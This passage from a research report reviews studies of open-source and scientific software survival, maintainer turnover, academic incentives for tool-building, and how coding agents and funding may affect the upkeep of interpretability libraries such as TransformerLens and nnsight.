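| Computer science, compared with astronomy | 1.47 | 36% |
| Later start year | 1.86 | 28% |

The hazard ratios for dependents and core authors are for one step on a logarithmic scale. If these are natural logarithms, one step is a 2.7-fold increase. Doubling the number of core authors would then go with a hazard about 14% lower, and doubling the number of dependents with a hazard about 16% lower.

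An interpretability library may last longer if other packages depend on it, since users have a reason to help with upkeep. But a project that survives for ten years also has more time to gain dependents and core authors than one that stops after two, and the study can't separate these explanations.

The ratio for academic participation is small and rests on a crude measure. The researchers looked for core authors with .edu email addresses, which misses most universities outside the United States and academics who use private addresses. The researchers suggest that the short cycles of academic work may explain the higher hazard.

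The ratio of 1.86 for a later start is probably exaggerated. The researchers wonder whether open-source culture has changed drastically, but their filter would produce a similar pattern. SciCat excludes projects with no commit after November 2018, so a project that ran from 2010 to 2014 is missing, while one that ran from 2019 to 2021 can be included. Every project from 2010 therefore had to survive for more than eight years to qualify, and a standard survival analysis treats those years as evidence of durability. The average lifetimes are probably overestimated for the same reason.

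The comparison with other software is less vulnerable to this problem. For each scientific project, the team drew two non-scientific ones with similar numbers of commits and authors and a similar start date, and all the projects had to pass the same filters. The 8% difference in hazard is modest. It applies to projects that had already grown to several hundred commits, so it doesn't contradict the common complaint that researchers abandon their code soon after publication.

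### Why another study found a median of 15 days

SciCat's filters exclude most code of that kind. Only 8,547 of the 227,820 machine-learning projects the team checked from Papers with Code (under 4%) met the size and activity requirements.

Hasselbring, Carr and colleagues (2019), in *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software*, had no such filters. They collected more than 5,000 repositories with a link to a research publication, in three groups:

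| How they found the repositories | Number | Main subject | Median time from first to last commit | Share still live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repository cites a publication | 1,204 | Computational science, especially biology | 15 days | about half |
| A paper in the ACM digital library cites the repository | 1,091 | Computer science | 5 years | about half |
| A preprint on arXiv cites the repository | 2,872 | Mostly AI | 8 months | 75% |

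A third of the repositories in the first row had a lifespan of less than one day. Hasselbring and colleagues suggest that many scientists upload their code when the paper comes out and do any further work in private. In one genetics project, every commit was from 5 September 2014. Calling such a repository abandoned after a day makes little sense, because its authors may never have meant to develop it in public.

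The five-year figure has a different problem. The ACM papers often cite software that their authors didn't write, and companies maintain some of it, including Google's Guava libraries for Java.

The third group is closest to interpretability research. Its median of eight months mostly reflects how young the repositories were, so it isn't a typical lifetime either. Hasselbring and colleagues measured the time from the first commit to the latest one without adjusting for projects that were still going, and three quarters of this group had been active within the past year.

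### Quiet projects that start again

SciCat's six-month rule is close to the usual 180 days, but three of its creators, Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, have since questioned such rules in *Beyond the Grave* (2026). They tried different cut-offs on the 18,030 SciCat projects with suitable dates. All of these projects counted as abandoned with a one-month cut-off, and 8,010 did with a three-year cut-off. The cut-off matters less for comparisons between projects. When the original team tried cut-offs of up to two years, the same factors were still associated with longer or shorter lives.

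Of 12,570 projects that met the six-month definition in August 2023, 2,984 later received new commits. That is almost a quarter, but many of these revivals didn't last. Thakur and colleagues had trained students examine 750 of the revived projects:

- In 31.6%, work resumed and then declined again. This was the most common outcome.
- About 28% made a lasting recovery.
- In 11.5%, the revival was only automated commits or a single burst of activity.

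Within each category of software, the sample favoured projects with many stars, because these have more evidence to examine. The sampled projects had a median of 170 stars, compared with 9 for all abandoned SciCat projects, so the percentages may not apply to obscure software.

The students also tried to work out why each project had become inactive, but couldn't tell in 52.5% of cases. Among the rest, 156 projects had apparently reached a milestone or stopped adding features, while only 29 had stopped because the research was finished. This is some evidence against the idea that scientific software is usually abandoned once the paper is done, although the unexplained cases could change that conclusion.

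### Tools for testing robustness and fairness

Owotogbe and colleagues chose 28 robustness tools using criteria that suit a comparison with interpretability libraries. They started from 11 well-known tools, searched GitHub for others, and kept only reusable software with an open-source licence, excluding experiment scripts and code that only reproduced a paper. In January 2026, five of the tools were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived.

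The survival analysis leaves out the archived tool. For the other 27, the median time from the first commit to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. An estimated 92.44% were still active after one year and 30.42% after five.

The same paper also gives a lower set of estimates, with a median of 34.7 months and 25.5% of tools active after five years. This median is almost exactly 180 days shorter than the main one. The main analysis counts a tool as inactive from 180 days after its last commit, so the lower estimates probably count it as inactive from the last commit itself. SciCat also uses the date of the last commit, so 34.7 months is the better figure for comparing the two studies.

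With only 27 tools, either set of estimates could be quite inaccurate, especially beyond five years. Whether a tool counts as active also depends on the cut-off. Six of the 22 inactive tools had received a commit in 2025, so under a one-year rule as many as 11 of the 28 might have counted as active.

Owotogbe and colleagues modelled their work on *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025), a study of software for detecting and reducing bias in machine-learning models. Mim, Vares and colleagues classed 32.2% of these fairness tools as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived. They also report that 53% became inactive within their first three years. By the lower estimates for robustness tools, 46.8% were still active after three years, so about the same proportion had become inactive.

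The agreement is encouraging but shouldn't carry much weight. Mim and colleagues give the number of tools as 50, 61 and 62 in different parts of the paper, and their percentages fit a total of 59. They also predicted each fairness tool's status with a classifier trained on 1,003 other repositories, rather than with a simple rule about commits, so some of the labels may be wrong.

Both studies found that company-backed tools tended to be busier. Mim and colleagues describe tools from industry and other non-academic organisations as the most stable. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM donated to a part of the Linux Foundation in 2020, has by far the most commits of the robustness tools. Industry produced 43% of the fairness tools and a much smaller share of the robustness tools. This might be one reason more of the fairness tools were active, although the studies' different methods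 could also explain the gap.

### When the main developers leave

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* examines how often popular GitHub projects lose their main developers and how often they survive the loss. It covers 1,932 projects, uses the truck factor to identify the main developers, and counts them as gone after a year without commits. In 315 projects (16%), all the main developers had left. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because at least one new main developer took over. TransformerLens, which Nanda handed to Bloom and Bloom to Meyer, would probably count as a survivor.

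A single new developer was enough in 86% of the rescues, and 64% of the successors took on the role within a year of the loss. The researchers also surveyed 33 successors, about half of whom had stepped in because they used the software themselves. The most common barrier was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting access to the main repository. A maintainer who plans to leave can remove the second barrier by giving someone else full access first.

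The researchers waited a year because many main developers return after shorter breaks. When they tested shorter periods, 41% of main developers had at some point gone more than six months without a commit and then returned. With a one-year limit, the figure fell to 18%. A 180-day rule can therefore easily count an ordinary break as a departure, particularly in a library with only one main developer.

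*Myth* repeats the analysis on 36,464 projects, most of them less popular, and the results are much worse. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those projects had found a replacement. Of the projects that lost all their main developers, 70% did so within their first three years.

Popularity probably explains part of the difference, since a project with more users has more potential successors. The studies also define departure differently. In the earlier study, a developer counts as having left only if the project's latest commit came at least a year after their own. If everyone stops at the same time, no loss is recorded, so that study's figure of 41% applies mainly to projects that somebody was still working on. The replication appears to count simultaneous departures as losses, which would lower its survival rate.

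### The best comparison for interpretability libraries

In SciCat's terms, most interpretability libraries are tools for one field. Dumas likewise calls TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene specialised libraries. PyTorch and transformers are closer to infrastructure, and the scripts that accompany an interpretability paper are code for one publication.

Robustness tools resemble interpretability libraries more closely than SciCat's average tool does. Most come from academic groups, are written in Python and must keep up with frameworks such as PyTorch. They serve a young field whose methods change quickly. A reasonable starting assumption is that half of new interpretability libraries will stop receiving commits within about three years, and perhaps a quarter will still be active after five. SciCat's half-life of 4.5 years for tools in one field is longer, but SciCat included only projects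 with at least 300 commits.

The six libraries seem to be doing better than this. By December 2026, Captum was seven years old, TransformerLens and baukit four, pyvene and nnsight three, and SAELens two, counting only completed years. Applying the lower robustness estimates to those ages gives an expected total of about two active libraries:

0.057 + 2 × 0.298 + 2 × 0.468 + 0.623 = 2.2

Four appear to be active, although the latest records for TransformerLens and SAELens are several months old.

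The six libraries are included here because people still use or discuss them, so their survival doesn't show that interpretability libraries last longer than robustness tools. A library that its author dropped after three months in 2022 would have had little chance of being chosen. If researchers released 30 libraries in 2022 and five are still active, a list of the best-known ones today could easily include four of those five, and its survival rate would be much higher than the overall rate of 17%.

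Six libraries would be too few to reliably estimate the share that remain active, even if they had been drawn at random. With four of the six active, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 22% to 96%. The libraries also aren't independent, since some share a maintainer or a research group. One may even become inactive because another is succeeding, as probably happened with baukit and nnsight.

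### A sample that could give a survival rate

A proper study would have to select libraries by their release, regardless of what happened to them afterwards. Researchers could start with every reusable package for reading, changing or explaining a neural network's activations whose first public commit fell between, say, 2019 and 2025. They should set no minimum number of stars, commits or authors. They should include one-lab codebases but label them, so that their survival can be compared with that of libraries meant for outsiders.

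No complete list of such packages exists, so the researchers would have to combine several:

- Older surveys and package lists, such as the one by Ferrando and colleagues from 2024, would recover tools that people have since forgotten.
- *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) is a review that recorded whether each method had an open-source implementation.
- *SemRepo* (2026) links research software to papers, which could help find repositories that never became packages.
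- PyPI and archives of public code would add packages that no paper mentions.

A study of how long these libraries survive should add new tools as they appear. One candidate is CircuitKIT, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) released because studying circuits (groups of model components that perform a task together) required people to combine separate implementations. They call it "source-available", a term that often means a more restrictive licence than open source, so the study would need a rule for such cases before it began.

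The analysis has to allow for libraries that enter the study late. A library that began in 2022 and was found through a 2024 survey should count only from age two, because the researchers would probably never have found it if it had disappeared earlier. The same correction would deal with the problem in SciCat's start-year result.

The study should also record more than the last commit. It could report inactivity after 180 days, one year and two years, ignore automated commits, and count a revival as a separate event. It should distinguish libraries whose development stopped from those whose code moved to another package, as the SAE classes in TransformerLens moved to SAELens. To check whether libraries without recent commits still work, the researchers could install each library once a year with current versions of PyTorch and transformers and run the same small experiment, such as the patching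 test with France and Italy.

Long-lived libraries have more time to gain dependents, so a study of whether dependents help a library survive would need to count them at a fixed age. For example, it could count each library's dependents two years after release and then check which libraries survived to five years. The same approach would work for funding, company backing and the number of maintainers.

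The size of the field limits what such a study could find. With 60 libraries, an estimated survival rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is good enough for a rough base rate. Comparing groups takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given hazard ratio between two groups of equal size, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

number of libraries that stop = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

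For a hazard ratio of 2, this comes to about 65 libraries, which may be achievable. For the ratio of 1.08 that SciCat found for academic participation, it comes to about 5,300, almost certainly far more interpretability libraries than have been written.

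## Why laboratories write new tools or join existing ones

A researcher who needs a feature that a library lacks can either send a change to its maintainers or write a separate tool. Writing a separate tool doesn't require anyone's approval and can lead to a paper, while contributing the change saves other people from having to write it but brings its author little reward. Studies of scientific software suggest that this difference in reward is an important reason why scientists so often write new tools, although there can also be good technical reasons to do so.

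### Credit for papers and for repairs

In *Incentives and Integration In Scientific Software Production*, Howison and Herbsleb (2013) traced what happened to outside improvements to BLAST, a program maintained by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) that biologists use to search databases for similar DNA and protein sequences. They searched the literature and the web for modified versions and interviewed eight people who had worked on BLAST. They had no interviews for three published versions, so they relied on papers and websites for those.

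| Improvement | Who made it | Main motive | Did NCBI merge the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC/Compaq BLAST | A computer maker | Selling computers | Yes |
| A/G BLAST | Apple and Genentech | Selling computers | Yes |
| Mac OS X port | A biologist, on a daily train commute | Fun | Yes |
| WU-BLAST | A biologist at Washington University | Academic credit | No |
| GPU-BLAST | Two researchers in computational optimisation | Academic credit | No |
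| FSA-BLAST, CS-BLAST, CUDA-BLAST | Academics | Academic credit | No |

The authors who wanted academic credit were happy to publish their code but wary of merging it into NCBI's program, because users would then run that program and cite the original BLAST paper. One author feared that the improvements "would be consumed". A joint paper could have solved this, but it would have taken citations from the papers NCBI's team had already written. The computer makers didn't have this worry, and they benefited from merging because their customers trusted the official version more and NCBI took over the upkeep.

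Howison and Herbsleb described in 2011 how a physicist who writes software gets little credit for it as a physicist unless it leads to new physics.

The table shows a clear pattern, but the evidence for its cause is thin, because the researchers inferred the motive for the last three versions from the fact that their authors had published papers. The companies also had time and contacts at NCBI, as well as a different motive. DEC's staff worked with NCBI to merge their changes, and Apple invited NCBI's developers to its headquarters to explain its changes to them. An academic without that time or those contacts might have failed to get code merged even if they cared little about citations.

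A more technical explanation is that the old BLAST code was hard to change. NCBI later rewrote it in separate modules, which should have made merging easier. But Howison reported in a talk, *Academic reputation and scientific software development*, that the redesign had little effect and people kept making separate versions. The evidence for this is also weak, because the 2013 paper includes only one improvement based on the new code, GPU-BLAST.

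The conflict is probably milder in interpretability research. BLAST's staff merged outside code under their own usernames, whereas GitHub shows who wrote each change, and an employer can look it up. TransformerLens has dozens of contributors, so many people are willing to send changes to a library they use. Still, its suggested citation in 2024 named only Nanda and Bloom. A contributor who added a model got a line in the release notes, while the developers of nnsight and pyvene published papers on their libraries.

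A package built on top of another avoids the conflict, because it keeps its own name and can have its own paper. nnterp and Murano are both built this way. Howison and Herbsleb recommend this arrangement for scientific software generally, with a small core and separate components whose authors are easy to identify.

### The extra work of sharing

Even a researcher who doesn't care about credit may find that sharing a tool takes too much time. Trainer, Chaihirunkarn and colleagues (2015), in *From Personal Tool to Community Resource*, interviewed 39 developers and users from four scientific software projects. Three of the projects (Biopython, Bioclipse and Bioconductor) serve biologists, and the fourth, NetLogo, is for simulations. The interviews turned up five kinds of extra work:

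- managing the community, for example by reviewing other people's code
- maintaining the code, including repairs after a dependency changes
- teaching and mentoring
- answering questions and adding features that users request
- anticipating what other people will need, which includes writing documentation and examples

One NetLogo developer estimated that making code maintainable and accessible took at least 30% more effort. Reviewing a Bioconductor package usually took an afternoon. Much of the work continues for as long as people use the software.

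Trainer and colleagues argue that sharing software can still benefit science as a whole. Suppose a program takes ten hours to write and, using the NetLogo estimate, another three to make usable by others. If one colleague would otherwise have written the same program, sharing it saves time overall if the colleague can learn to use it in less than seven hours. However, only the colleague saves time, because the author has spent three extra hours.

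People were most willing to do the work when they needed the result themselves, when it was part of their job, or when they felt obliged to. One student ignored a feature request because nobody was paying for it. Another participant kept fixing an old NetLogo extension because a former professor was reporting the bugs.

Bioconductor relied less on goodwill. It had a short checklist for new packages, required documentation with working examples, and expected every package to have a named maintainer to handle bug reports. In return, authors got a mark of quality they could mention in a paper. Bioconductor and NetLogo also had paid developers, but 32 of the 39 people interviewed were volunteers.

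### When a separate tool makes sense

NCBI's developers rewrote BLAST because years of unplanned additions had made its code fragile. A library that tried to meet every need in interpretability could end up the same way. Someone who trains SAEs on image models has little use for code that handles text, and someone who only wants to swap one activation can do it in ten lines of baukit, which are much easier to check than a large library.

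Separate tools let people try out ideas before a maintainer is convinced. WU-BLAST was the first version of BLAST that could find matches with gaps in the sequence, and NCBI later added the feature with its own code. Comparing two independent implementations can also reveal mistakes in either one. TransformerLens' developers found errors in their rewritten models by comparing them with Hugging Face's.

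The most visible drawback of having separate libraries is that they use different names for the same parts of a model. No set of names is scientifically better than the others, but researchers spend time translating between them.

Rewriting a method can also change the result. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, cite Edward Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up, and 63.5% of the papers met that standard. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped. Some of the failures may have been due to flaws in the papers, but a laboratory that writes its own version of a published method also risks failing to reproduce the published results.

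There is therefore a good case for several competing SAE designs, but a much weaker one for several ways to name a layer or load a model.

### Code reuse in 55,377 conference papers

Hicsonmez and colleagues also measured code reuse across machine learning. They downloaded 55,377 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, then used a language model to find each paper's code and record whether it acknowledged other repositories. They adjusted the model's instructions until its answers matched a human reader's on 100 papers.

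The most acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements. Many of the top repositories are for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other researchers adapt.

Researchers evidently gather around a few popular starting points, but they don't necessarily maintain them together. The study treats an acknowledgement as a sign that someone borrowed or modified code. A laboratory can copy a popular repository, thank its authors and never send back a correction, while a paper whose code imports TransformerLens may not acknowledge it at all. The 81.5% is also a share of the reuse that takes place, so it doesn't measure how much reuse there is.

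The study's other counts are more useful for judging how common reuse is:

| Year | Papers accepted | Papers with working links to code | Of those, share acknowledging other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7,654 | 3,006 | 30% |
| 2023 | 11,186 | 5,207 | 39% |
| 2025 | 18,029 | 8,432 | 40% |

These are totals for the three years in which all five conferences took place. Acknowledged reuse became more common between 2021 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. Most papers with public code still don't acknowledge reusing anyone else's code.

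Papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. This gives researchers a reason to publish their code, though not to merge it into somebody else's library. The difference may arise because better-known groups are more likely to publish their code, but the incentive remains.

### What coding agents change

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test code on request, make building a private tool much less work. If an agent cuts the ten-hour program to one hour, a colleague who needs two hours to learn the shared version is better off asking an agent for a new one. But agents can also read documentation and use a library for the researcher, so learning a shared tool takes less work too.

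Coding agents can write a laboratory's tools, but checking the code is harder to avoid. An agent could make a mistake that causes no error message, like the wrong position encoding in TransformerLens' version of Llama. One user who notices such a mistake in a shared library can get it fixed for everyone, while laboratories with private tools each have to find their own.

Agents should also reduce the work of upkeep, and TransformerLens already uses Claude to draft adapters. But evidence from open-source projects in general is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites research in which agents did best on simple, low-risk changes such as documentation, and another study that linked their use to more complex code. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) cites research in which code from agents needed more changes after merging, and maintainers were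 less likely to accept large contributions.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), an analysis of 281 AI policies from popular projects, reports that contributions are increasing because code is now easy to generate. An earlier analysis of 118 such policies found that most were favourable to AI. Someone still has to review the contributions, and TransformerLens had enough contributors but too few reviewers when Meyer took over. Agents that write more changes would lengthen the review queue at a project like this unless they also did some of the reviewing.

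*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known warning about agents. "Vibe coding" means letting an agent build software with little or no manual programming. In the paper's economic model, agents have two opposite effects. They make software cheaper to build, which encourages people to start projects. But users who rely on agents don't read a project's documentation, report bugs or come across its paid products, so maintainers gain less from each user.

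Let v be the share of use that goes through agents, and r the maintainers' reward per user as a fraction of what it used to be. For people to keep starting as many projects as before, the model requires

r ≥ (1 − v)^0.1

If agents account for 70% of use, maintainers must keep at least 0.3^0.1, or about 89%, of their reward, so it can fall by at most 11%. If they earn nothing from use through agents, the reward falls by 70%. To limit the fall to 11%, they would need about 84% of their income to come from sources that don't depend on use, such as grants.

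The web-design toolkit Tailwind fits this account. Its downloads have risen, but its creator reported in January 2026 that visits to the documentation were down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down almost 80%. The exact thresholds are less convincing because nobody had estimated how readily users switch between open-source packages, so Koren and colleagues borrowed a figure from a study of video games.

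In *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, Whitacre (2026), who then worked for the software company Sentry, accepts that agents harm businesses that depend on attention. But he argues that open source isn't a business model and that developers fund it in other ways. This objection applies well to interpretability libraries, which are supported by grants, donations, salaries and spare time. A drop in visits to nnsight's documentation wouldn't directly cost its developers money.

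Packages could lose citations when agents use them, because the researcher may not know which packages an agent used. Several developers interviewed by Trainer and colleagues put download counts and citations in their reports to funders, so losing citations could eventually affect grants too.

*Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a post on the forum Tildes, quotes an article about experiments by Koren's group with six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads but not the engagement that usually motivates maintainers to continue. If agents tend to choose well-known packages, they could strengthen established interpretability libraries and make it harder for new ones to find users.

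The model also suggests that agents could increase the number of packages people share. That number is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of sharing, which includes documentation and upkeep. Koren and colleagues keep that cost fixed, but if agents halved it and the reward stayed the same, the number of shared packages would double. Agents can now do much of the extra work described in the 2015 interviews, such as writing examples and adapting to a changed dependency.

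### Paying for maintenance

Organisations contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' time, according to a 2024 survey that Koren and colleagues cite. In science, the closest equivalent is the research software engineer, a programmer employed to write and maintain code for researchers. Bioconductor's paid developers reviewed new packages, managed releases and helped users. nnsight has engineers paid through NDIF's grant.

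Trainer and colleagues found that even paid developers at Bioconductor and NetLogo spent much of their free time answering questions. At NetLogo, requests from the scientist who held the grant often took priority over user-reported bugs. A grant for new features may therefore do little for maintenance.

Some projects also found help through Google Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software. A few students kept contributing afterwards. But each student needed about three months of regular mentoring, and Biopython had to limit the number it accepted because its mentors were short of time.

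Meyer's time at TransformerLens is the closest thing to a test of maintenance funding in interpretability. The library's upkeep clearly improved, but the improvement began before the crowdfunding, and nobody knows what would have happened without the money. But at the $10,000 Meyer requested for two months, a full year would cost only $60,000, or about $120 for each of the 500 public repositories said to rely on the library. Few laboratories could replace it for that amount, even with an AI agent.

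Larger studies don't yet show how well such funding works. Scientific projects in SciCat lasted somewhat longer if a core author had a US government address, but agencies may choose to work on projects that were already likely to last. A funder with more good applications than money could learn more by choosing among the borderline ones at random and checking five years later which libraries still ran.

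Howison and Herbsleb suggest grants for merging rival projects. Each grant would bring the projects' leaders together and require a joint paper, so that everyone involved had something to cite. SAE training would be a good place to try this, since developers of SAELens and dictionary_learning have already written a benchmark paper together.
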